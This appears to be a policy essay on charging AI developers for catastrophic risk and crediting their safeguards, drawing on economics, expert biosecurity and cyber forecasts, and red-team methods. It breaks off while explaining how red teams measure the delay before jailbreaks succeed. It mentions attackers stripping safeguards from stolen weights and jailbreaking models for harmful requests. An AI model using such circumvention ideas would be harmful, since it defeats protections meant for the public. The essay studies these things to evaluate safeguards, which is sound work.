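# Crediting safeguards in a risk-based charge on AI developers

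## A charge on estimated risk and the problem of crediting safeguards

A risk charge is a fee, tax or premium that rises with the harm an activity is likely to cause. Economists have long proposed such charges for pollution and call them Pigouvian taxes, after Arthur Pigou. A factory that pays for the damage its smoke does to the neighbors has a reason to make less smoke. The same idea could apply to the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Some of the harm people fear from these systems is catastrophic, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help or an AI system escaping human control. A developer would bear only a small part of such a loss, so a government might charge it each year for the risk.

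A sensible charge would fall when the developer adds a safeguard, and this reduction is the credit. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of the harm, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, identity checks on users, or strong security around the computers that hold a model. Nobody can observe how much risk a safeguard removes, so the regulator has to credit an estimate. The developer knows the system best and pays less when the estimate is high. Regulators, courts and insurers have faced this problem with fuel depots, nuclear plants, storm-proofed houses, bank capital, corporate crime and liability cover. AI developers have begun to publish estimates of what their own safeguards achieve.

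### The formula and an invented example

Let *p* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe before anyone counts the safeguards, and *H* the harm in dollars if it happens. Their product is the gross risk. Let *r* be the share of the gross risk that the safeguards truly remove, and *c* the share that the regulator credits. Then:

charge = *p* × *H* × (1 − *c*)

The residual risk, which is the harm society should expect with the safeguards in place, is *p* × *H* × (1 − *r*). Over-crediting occurs when the credit *c* exceeds the true reduction *r*, and the developer then underpays by *p* × *H* × (*c* − *r*). The developer overpays if the credit is too small.

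Suppose that, without safeguards, a system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. A charge equal to the expected harm would be $100 million a year. The developer claims that its safeguards remove 90% of the risk, the regulator agrees, and the charge drops to $10 million. If the safeguards remove only 50%, the charge should have been $50 million, and the developer has underpaid by $40 million a year.

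Lost revenue is arguably the smaller part of the damage, because the credit also steers what the developer buys. Take two safeguards that each earn 40 points of credit on the same $100 million charge:

| | Paper safeguard | Working safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | $2 million | $30 million |
| Saving on the charge | $40 million | $40 million |
| True cut in expected harm | $2 million (2 points) | $40 million (40 points) |
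| Developer's net gain | $38 million | $10 million |
| Society's net gain | zero | $10 million |

A paper safeguard is one that earns credit through documents or formal steps and does little else. Here it pays the developer almost four times as much as the safeguard that works, so a developer with the staff and patience for only one will choose the paper safeguard. If the regulator had credited each at its true value, the paper safeguard would have saved the developer $2 million, the same amount it cost, and the working one would still have earned $10 million. An inaccurate credit can therefore be worse than one that is only too generous, because it reverses the order in which safeguards are worth having.

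### Why experience does not correct the credit

An insurer that gives a discount for car alarms can count thefts from cars with and without them, and correct the discount the next year. Rare catastrophes don't provide enough data to do this. In the example, a 90% reduction would leave a yearly chance of 0.01%, and a 50% reduction would leave 0.05%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% in the first case and 99.5% in the second, so a decade without one is almost no evidence for either. It would take roughly 7,500 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favor the developer's claim of 90% over 50% by 20 to 1. If the reduction is actually 50%, the first catastrophe would come after 2,000 years on average, and it would count against the claim by only 5 to 1.

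Pooling records from ten developers would cut those waits by a factor of ten, to centuries, but developers replace their models within months. A regulator should also collect records of smaller incidents, which happen more often. However, minor misuse is evidence about catastrophes only to the extent that the same safeguard stops both, and a filter that stops amateurs may not slow down a trained microbiologist.

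That leaves four kinds of indirect evidence. The regulator can credit *money spent*, which auditors can verify. But spending measures a safeguard's cost rather than its effect, so an inexpensive safeguard that works earns little credit. The regulator can also credit *documents*, such as a published safety policy, a written procedure or a signed assessment. An inspector can quickly confirm that these exist, but a developer can produce them almost as quickly. *Test results* come closer to measuring a safeguard's effect. A red team, people paid to try to defeat a safeguard, may find that it blocks 95 of 100 attacks. But someone must still convert that result into a reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe, and real attackers may have more time or better ideas. *Forecasts* are the only kind of evidence already in the formula's units, since the regulator can ask experts to estimate *r* directly.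 But errors in the forecasts, like errors in the credit, go uncorrected in years without a catastrophe.

### What the credit should equal

The regulator should set *c* to the expected value of *r* given whatever evidence it has. Because the charge falls in a straight line as *c* rises, the average charge will then equal the average residual risk across all developers who present the same evidence, though some will overpay and others underpay. The expected value is not the same as the developer's best guess or the result of its best test, and it has to weight scenarios by their harm. A filter that stops nine attackers in ten removes far less than 90% of the expected harm if the one it misses is the only one capable of killing millions.

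The expected value depends on how the evidence reached the regulator as well as on what it is. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime. A buyer should wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

Another invented case shows the size of the effect. Half of all safeguards are strong and remove 80% of the risk, and the other half are weak and remove 20%. A strong safeguard passes a certain test 80% of the time, and a weak one passes 30% of the time. Before any test, the expected reduction in risk is 50%. If the regulator orders a single test and the safeguard passes, the expected reduction rises to about 64%. If the developer instead runs the test five times in private and submits one pass, nearly every strong safeguard will pass at least once, but so will 83% of the weak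 ones. The submitted pass then supports an expected reduction of only 53%. Even though no one has forged a result, a regulator who still credits 64% undercharges the developer by an average of $11 million a year on a $100 million charge.

Economic theory has a hopeful answer to this, called unraveling. If firms can prove their results and disclosure costs little, the firm with the best results will disclose them, then the firm with the next best, and so on until only the firm with the worst results stays silent. A regulator can encourage this by treating every missing result as a bad one, but only if it knows that a result is missing. It doesn't know this when tests are private, which is a good reason to make developers register each test before they run it, or to have someone else run it.

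### When one task is easier to measure than another

The credit can do harm even if the regulator solves the selection problem and measures one safeguard perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) described the mechanism for employment contracts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their opening case is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favor of whatever the test covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even when the test reliably measures what it covers, because pay affects which tasks people focus on as well as how hard they work.

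In their model an agent divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and another that it can't. When the measurement has no error, the best reward per unit of the measured task is:

reward = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the cost of further work on the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. If neither task affects the cost of the other, *C*₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay the full value *B*₁. The more the tasks compete for the agent's time, the lower the reward should be, and it can be zero or negative. If the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward should exceed *B*₁.

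One of their propositions concerns a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus, however small, would lead the contractor to focus entirely on finishing on time.

The parallel with AI is close enough to be a concern. A developer that earns credit for its filter's score on a standard test has a reason to move its best people to improving that score, and away from investigating odd behavior that no test covers or keeping staff willing to report bad news. How far the result carries over depends on two assumptions. The first is that the contractor will do a certain amount of good work without a bonus, which is why the flat fee works. It is doubtful how much safety work a developer in a commercial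 race would do without credit. The second is that the time available is fixed, as it is for a teacher. A developer can hire more people, but experienced safety researchers and computing time are scarce, so some competition between tasks surely remains.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that, besides withholding the reward, an employer can restrict the activities that compete for attention, and that such restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes how Holmström moved over his career from narrow models of performance pay to models in which firms rely heavily on nonfinancial instruments. This suggests that a regulator should simply require some safeguards and give credit only for those it can measure well.

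### The cost of too little credit

If a cautious regulator responds to these problems by keeping credits small, it can discourage safeguards that are worth their cost. The working safeguard in the earlier example costs $30 million and removes $40 million of expected harm. If the regulator credits it with 25 points instead of 40, the developer would spend $30 million to save $25 million, so it is better off without the safeguard. Society then loses a net benefit of $10 million. Any credit below 30 points has the same result.

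If safeguards earn no credit, the charge becomes a tax on having a powerful model. The developer can still pay less by building less, but it saves nothing by building the same thing more safely. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) states the general rule that a tax meant to correct behavior changes nothing at the margin unless the payer can still reduce the taxed quantity. Discounting all claims equally also hurts honest developers most. If the regulator halves every claim, a developer that doubles its claims loses nothing, while an honest one is charged for risk it has already removed. The discount for doubtful evidence has to shrink when a developer supplies better evidence, or no developer will pay to produce it.

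### A model in which risk taxes fall short

Besides the problem of estimating *r*, developers and society may disagree in good faith about the risk itself. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer may release its system to everyone or try it on a limited group, which reveals something about the harm. In the second, it decides whether to sell to everyone or withdraw. The harm grows with the number of users, and the developer is more optimistic about it than society is.

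In this model, a tax on harm after it happens works perfectly if everyone shares the same beliefs. If the developer is an optimist, it expects to pay little tax and releases too much. Limited liability worsens the problem because a firm ignores damages larger than it can pay. Both problems are reasons to use a risk charge, which is set in advance from the regulator's own estimate.

The advance tax comes closer to the best outcome but still falls short, for two reasons. The developer suffers some of the harm itself and underestimates that part, so the tax has to make up the difference. The developer also expects a trial to go well, and so overvalues running one. To correct for either, the regulator would need to know what the developer privately believes, and a developer who is asked will feign pessimism to get a lower bill. Credits for safeguards tempt developers to feign confidence instead,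 so a developer's stated opinion is poor evidence in both cases. The best policy in the model is a permit scheme in which the regulator either allows release or limits it to a trial, then uses the results to approve the AI system or order its withdrawal.

Even when beliefs are private, a simple tax per user gets the second-period decision right. The tax is zero for a system that does more good than harm and takes all the revenue from one that doesn't. It falls short only in the first period, when the decision is how many people should try a system whose risks are still unknown. A tax schedule with sudden jumps, which confiscates revenue from any developer that departs from the plan, would do as well as permits. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge outcomes by society's beliefs, so their case weakens if the developer is right. They accept that taxes do well where developers know much more than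 regulators and the two sides roughly agree. They also report that in a later model by the economist Joshua Gans, which has no private disagreement, advance taxes can reach the best outcome.

In their benchmark model, a developer can limit or withdraw its system but can't add safeguards to make it safer, so the model can't show how a credit for safeguards should work. The model does support keeping the power to order trials and refuse approval alongside any charge, particularly for a new system, for which there is the least evidence.

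### Proposals to reward safety spending

Most proposals to promote AI safety through the tax code subsidize safety work instead of charging for risk. In *Racing to Safety*, the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the rewards while everyone shares the worst risks. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. The abstract of an earlier draft, which TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* reproduces, included escalating tax penalties for non-compliance, which are closer to a risk charge.

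*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) uses the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as a precedent. This US law gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel notes that the companies already had money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Arbel thinks AI companies need the same kind of incentive, and cites OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it 1% to 2%.

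Arbel says the most serious objection is that safety work is hard to tell from general improvement of a model. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models get more capable, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. Arbel replies that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense, especially given the risk to their reputations. This seems to me to dismiss too easily the simpler trick of claiming safety credit for general improvements.

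The reply addresses diversion but not relabeling. A company that renames work it had already planned diverts nothing, runs little risk and still collects the credit. Arbel says the companion article designs attestation and audit mechanisms with this problem in mind, and the proposal depends heavily on them.

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a more detailed scheme that would give developers a 25% tax credit on qualifying research. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it will manage risk as its models improve. The eight qualifying research areas include protection against attacks, but also fairness, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. The credit would lapse after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push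 AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a fictional developer with $1 billion in income and $40 million in qualifying research. Haykel takes 25% of the research spending, or $10 million, and describes it as income exempt from tax. At the 21% federal corporate rate, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would save the full $10 million. The example also applies the 25% to all of the spending, so a developer that raised its budget by one dollar would seem to qualify for the whole amount.

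This is a credit for money and documents, and it does not depend on whether risk fell. That is a reasonable way to pay for research, whose benefits spread to other companies and may take years to appear. It would be a poor way to set *c*, because $40 million of research on fairness would earn the same reduction as $40 million of work on blocking bioweapons.

### AI taxation in late 2026

Neither proposal has become law. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether, before 2029, the US or the UK will enact a tax incentive for passing an independent AI security audit, and it found no such US bill that had got past the proposal stage. Taxes on AI more broadly have become a political issue, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) points out that taxes on labor supply two-thirds of US federal revenue and that this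 revenue would shrink if AI replaced workers. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressives' plans to spread the gains of the AI boom, including taxes on tokens, the units of text that models process, and on the energy that data centers use. Faivre and Cen list a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax directly on data centers' electricity use.

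*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) is the fullest inventory of measures that governments have enacted, politicians have proposed, or a legislature could adopt. They fall on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and wealth or business income in general. None of the 34 is a charge on a developer's estimated catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on others, but they call its probability and expected harm inherently speculative. No government appears to levy a risk charge on AI developers. The closest alternatives are proposals, such as Cristian Trout's for a fee in return for a government indemnity, and plans for insurers that would price developers' safeguards.

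Ramzanali also gives a practical reason to prefer a charge to a subsidy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, so an ordinary tax credit would be worth nothing to them for now. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or tradeable for developers that run at a loss. A reduction in a risk charge would not need such a provision, because a developer would owe the charge whether or not it made a profit.

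## Expert forecasts of what biosecurity safeguards are worth

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) comes closest to a full design for a risk charge on AI developers. Under its proposal, developers would have to pay the US government a fee for each training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a certain size. In return, the government would indemnify them against disasters too large for any private insurer.

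The US already indemnifies nuclear plants, for a fee that was set by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout objects that an operator could pay less by building a smaller plant but not by running a safer one, and wants AI developers' fees to depend on the risk. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey, perhaps yearly, would supply the probabilities. Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would also have to take part in the latest survey before they could train a large model.

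Trout's sample survey question is how likely a given disaster is, within a given time, for an AI system trained with a given amount of computing. A charge based on the answers would vary with the size of the system, much as the nuclear fee varied with the size of the plant. To credit a safeguard, surveyors would have to ask the question twice, once for a system with the safeguard and once for the same system without it.

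### How the Bayesian Truth Serum scores an answer

A regulator can't pay forecasters for accuracy until the outcome is known, which may take centuries for rare catastrophes. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a reward paid after a global catastrophe would be a weak incentive. Trout's survey would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. This method scores each answer against the other answers instead of against the truth.

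Each respondent picks an answer from a fixed list, then predicts what share of all respondents will pick each one. The chosen answer earns an information score:

information score = log (actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* has a simple example: that 2013 paper supposes that 50% of people choose an answer when the predictions averaged 25%. The answer is surprisingly common, and it scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the predictions had averaged 75%, the same answer would have scored −0.41. Each respondent's prediction also earns a score, which is highest when the prediction matches the actual shares:

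prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × log (own prediction ÷ actual share)

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) sets out a version in which the total is the prediction score plus a weighted information score, and the organizer chooses the weight.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do.

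Suppose a survey asks whether the yearly chance of some disaster is above or below 0.1%. Everyone knows that either 60% of experts privately believe "above" or only 20% do, and that the two cases are equally likely. An expert who believes "above" treats that belief as evidence for the 60% case, and expects 50% of experts to agree. An expert who believes "below" expects only 33% to say "above". The average prediction lies between these figures, so experts on both sides expect their own answer to be surprisingly common compared with that average. If everyone else is honest, an expert who believes "above" can expect an information score of 0.11 for saying so and −0.19 for saying "below". An expert who believes "below" can expect 0.05 for saying so and −0.28 for saying "above".

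The proof needs a large group of respondents who start from the same background beliefs and draw on independent evidence. Lehmann notes that respondents in published surveys often start from very different beliefs. The method also works only with fixed categories, so the regulator would have to sort probabilities into bands, such as 0.01% to 0.1%. A safeguard that halved the risk might not move many experts' estimates into a lower band.

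Another problem is that honest answers barely outscore dishonest ones when everyone already knows how opinion is divided. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) attributes this finding to Prelec. Trout would therefore bar participants from polling experts just before the survey. But AI researchers often publish their opinions on risk, and a government that published its results each year would weaken its next survey.

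Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and could not yet recommend any for use in policy, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Most experiments on the Truth Serum haven't really tested its scoring formula, because researchers told participants that honesty would maximize their reward. Participants who heard this gave more honest answers, but they may simply have believed the statement. In one experiment without that statement, participants who saw their scores after each question became more accurate, which is better evidence for the formula itself. Trout agrees that the method needs more tests. A survey volunteer may accept the researchers' statement, but a developer with millions of dollars at stake would hire someone to check the formula.

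### Dropping the developer's answer from its own fee

The theory assumes that respondents care about their reward, not how the government uses their answers. A developer cares about both. Suppose the fee depends on the average of 100 answers, and honest answers would put it at $100 million. A developer that answers zero lowers its own fee by about $1 million, so the reward for honesty would have to be larger than that.

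Trout suggests either raising the payouts or ignoring each developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Under the second rule, with 100 developers, each one's fee would be based on the other 99 answers, so a developer could no longer lower its own fee by lying.

A's answer would still affect its competitors' fees. If all the developers agreed to report low risks, they would pay less. Trout expects such a deal to be unstable, because any developer that broke it would raise its competitors' fees at no cost to itself. However, the same incentive could lead a developer to exaggerate the risk.

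Collusion remains a weakness of the scoring as well as the fee. Lehmann reports that respondents can coordinate on false answers that pay at least as well as honest ones. In an experiment on a related method, people who played repeatedly soon learned to coordinate this way, and people paid a flat amount told the truth more often. That game was unusually easy to rig, but a handful of large developers who answer the same survey every year would also have many chances to learn how.

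Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that independent experts far outnumber developers. The last measure is probably the most reliable, because if five developers among 100 respondents all answered zero, each developer's fee would fall by only about 4%.

Dropping the developer's answer has a more serious drawback when the regulator is crediting safeguards. The regulator most needs to know how well one developer's safeguards work, and the rule discards the answer of the respondent who knows the most about them. The remaining respondents must rely on whatever the developer has chosen to show them, so the problem of selective disclosure returns.

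Reciprocal scoring, which Lehmann also reviews, is a simpler method. The organizer splits respondents into groups and rewards each group for a median forecast close to another group's. In a trial with 1,284 participants, some earned more by predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They were about as accurate as participants paid for being right, and more accurate than those on flat pay. But experts may withhold unusual knowledge under this method, because the other group is unlikely to have it.

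### What the experts predicted

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which includes forecasts of how effective one package of safeguards would be. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various assumptions about AI.

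The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the medians. With no assumption about AI, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus, the figure rose to 1.25%. It then fell to 0.4% on the further assumption that governments and developers had put three safeguards in place:

- Developers keep the weights of frontier models closed. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who can download them can also remove the model's refusals.
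- Developers protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.
- Major economies require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order to screen their customers and orders.

### Turning the medians into a credit

The size of the credit depends on which risk the regulator starts from:

| Base | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Reduction |
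| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% |
| Risk added by AI | 0.95 points | 0.1 points | 89% |

If such an epidemic would do $1 trillion in harm, the safeguards prevent $8.5 billion of expected harm a year, whichever base the regulator uses. But the regulator would miscalculate the bill if it took the percentage from one row and the charge from the other. For example, applying a 68% credit to the $9.5 billion that AI adds would leave developers owing about $3 billion, when the remaining expected harm from AI is only $1 billion.

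The risk that AI adds is the better base, since developers did not create the 0.3%. But the 89% figure is right only if the safeguards leave this 0.3% unchanged, and DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If screening cut the 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would account for half of the final 0.4%, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of the added risk instead of 89%.

Differences between medians are also only a rough guide to what experts think a safeguard does. These three invented experts have the same medians as the real panel:

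| | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Expert C | 5% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

The median risk falls by 68%, although two of the three experts think the safeguards do little. The charge should equal the expected harm, so a regulator that trusts all three experts equally should compare the average of their risk estimates with and without the safeguards. That average falls by 75%, almost entirely because of expert C. The regulator therefore needs both estimates from each expert, and it needs to examine closely those of the most worried experts, which will largely determine both the charge and the credit.

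Real forecasts of this kind vary even more. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by factors such as the share who would try and the share whom nobody would stop. The estimate rose from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards. The higher figure had a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These results resemble the larger survey's, but they are not independent confirmation because Righetti worked on both.

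### Sharing the credit for joint safeguards

AI developers control two of the three safeguards in the survey. The third is screening, which governments would require DNA companies to do. This leaves open how much credit AI developers may claim for the joint reduction in risk.

The answer depends on what each part would achieve alone. In this example, the middle two figures are invented:

| Safeguards in place | Yearly risk |
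| --- | --- |
| None | 1.25% |
| Model safeguards only | 0.75% |
| DNA screening only | 0.65% |
| Both | 0.4% |

The model safeguards remove 0.5 points if they come first, but only 0.25 if screening is already in place, because the two stop many of the same attackers. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result, averages each safeguard's contribution over every possible order in which the safeguards could be added. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to divide an increase in risk among its causes, and it works equally well for a reduction. Here it gives the model safeguards 0.375 points and screening 0.475, which add up to the full 0.85.

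This is a reasonable definition of a fair share but a poor way to set the credit. At $1 trillion in harm, developers would together save $3.75 billion a year. If the law requires screening anyway, their safeguards prevent only $2.5 billion of expected harm, so developers might spend $3 billion to prevent $2.5 billion in harm. The regulator should instead subtract the effect of compulsory screening from the gross risk, which would lower every developer's charge, and give credit only for the further reduction from model safeguards.

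Safeguards can also reinforce each other. Righetti lists getting around DNA screening among the ways that AI might help an attacker. A model that refuses to help with this makes the screening more effective, so its refusals may be worth more once screening exists.

Developers should not get credit for screening that isn't happening. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as separate choke points. The Belfer Center recommends that the US require screening of all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), including private-sector orders. Until governments adopt and enforce such rules, the 0.4% figure does not apply to the conditions developers operate in.

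The same problem arises between developers. In the survey's scenario, frontier models in general had closed weights, but one company's filters do little if an attacker can download an equally capable model from a rival.

### How the forecasts held up

The same survey included forecasts about AI that could soon be checked, unlike its forecasts of epidemics. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments, and most experts thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025. A regulator that had relied on the experts' dates would have set its charge as if the threat were five years away.

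This error was about when AI would gain an ability, but a credit depends on forecasts of what would follow if it did. A later survey allows an indirect check on those. The median expert had put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. After o3 did so, the institute surveyed another panel, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. This suggests that forecasters react more strongly to a hypothetical test result than to a real one, although it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the panels were different.

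The second panel also predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with AI models from mid-2025 as well, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the median forecasts of how many would complete all three tasks with what happened:

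| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The superforecasters did best, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small and there was only one trial, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, it is a reason not to fill a panel entirely with specialists.

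The experts had underestimated AI on the written test, but nearly everyone overestimated it in the laboratory, so a regulator can't correct expert forecasts by moving them all in one direction. The trial also settled little about the risk of catastrophe. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI increased the success rate from 5% to 25%. By their own estimates, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would little more than double the risk, so a safeguard that removed the whole gain would reduce the risk less than fivefold.

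### Disagreement about safeguards against computer worms

Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports forecasts by cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about worms that destroy or encrypt data. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round. They considered a future in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write "elite exploits", the rare attack code that lets a worm take over widely used software without any action by the user. In that future, the median expert put the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without that AI capability. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the figure without the capability.

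Respondents then compared two policies against an open release of the model's weights without safeguards. In one, the developer keeps the model closed, trains it to refuse harmful requests and protects it against jailbreaks. In the other, selected defenders get four months with an unrestricted version before the weights become public. The median respondent thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

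The experts' reasons are more useful than their median forecasts. Many thought that refusals would stop unskilled attackers but not skilled ones, who could steal the weights, strip out the safeguards and sell exploits to others. Some called red-teaming requirements "safety-washing". Others doubted that four months was enough to fix so much software, or thought that the later open release would cancel the benefit. Keeping a model closed also deprives defenders of its help, so a safeguard against worms could be worth less than it appears, depending on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. An average credit would hide these differences, so the regulator would do better to ask about each type of attacker separately and weight the answers by the harm each type could do.

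Forecasts of damage from worms, unlike those for epidemics, can also be checked against large past attacks. Halstead and Righetti count two since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, which implies average damage of around $1 billion a year. The median expert expected about $15 billion in 2026 without further progress in AI, and the median superforecaster expected $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti found these figures implausible and gave more weight to their other estimates. A charge based on the survey answers would have been at least ten times too high, even before any credits for safeguards were applied.

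These forecasts also aged quickly. The median respondents expected AI to bring elite exploits within reach of those hackers around 2030 or a little later. AI exploit writing then advanced so rapidly with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that Halstead and Righetti now think an open version of the model without safeguards might already meet the definition. An expert estimate used for a credit should expire after a short period, or earlier if a major new model is released.

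### Cyber risk models that leave safeguards out

Instead of asking for the total risk, the nonprofit SaferAI breaks it into parts. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each uses the same basic formula:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first estimated these factors for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. It then estimated how they would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cybersecurity tests. Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model simulate five experts, and a human expert checked for implausible values. In the scenario estimated by both methods,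 the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Murray and colleagues do not estimate the value of safeguards. They assume in their models that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because the attackers have bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model, so the results are estimates of gross risk. Murray and colleagues criticize AI companies' safety frameworks on the grounds that nobody can tell how much a mitigation reduces risk without measuring the risk, but their own models supply only the starting figure for that calculation.

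The formula could accommodate safeguards. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggest using quantitative risk models to find the bottlenecks in an attack and aim mitigations at them. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, expected damage rises sixfold. A filter that returned the chance of success to its old level would cut damage to twice the original, removing 80% of the increase. If half of the attackers could get around the filter, it would remove only 40%. A red team can attack the filter to produce evidence about that fraction, so that it doesn't rest on experts' guesses.

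## Turning red-team results into a risk reduction

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to convert red-team results into expected annual harm. They treat a safeguard as something that delays attackers. An attacker who must spend weeks getting around a model's refusals may give up, and one who persists has less time left to use the model's help.

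The method covers only novice attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues designed it for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a set threshold. The developer would release the model only if the estimated risk was below that threshold. A risk charge would be based on the estimate itself, which the same calculation supplies.

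The method follows the five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Developers should state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are considering, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they are strong enough, plan regular retests, and justify their conclusion. The institute also wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence. But a developer could follow all five steps without estimating how much risk its safeguards remove.

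### How a red team measures the delay

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Each member of the red team then tries to get useful answers to these requests from the protected model, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each member, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfill after a given amount of time.

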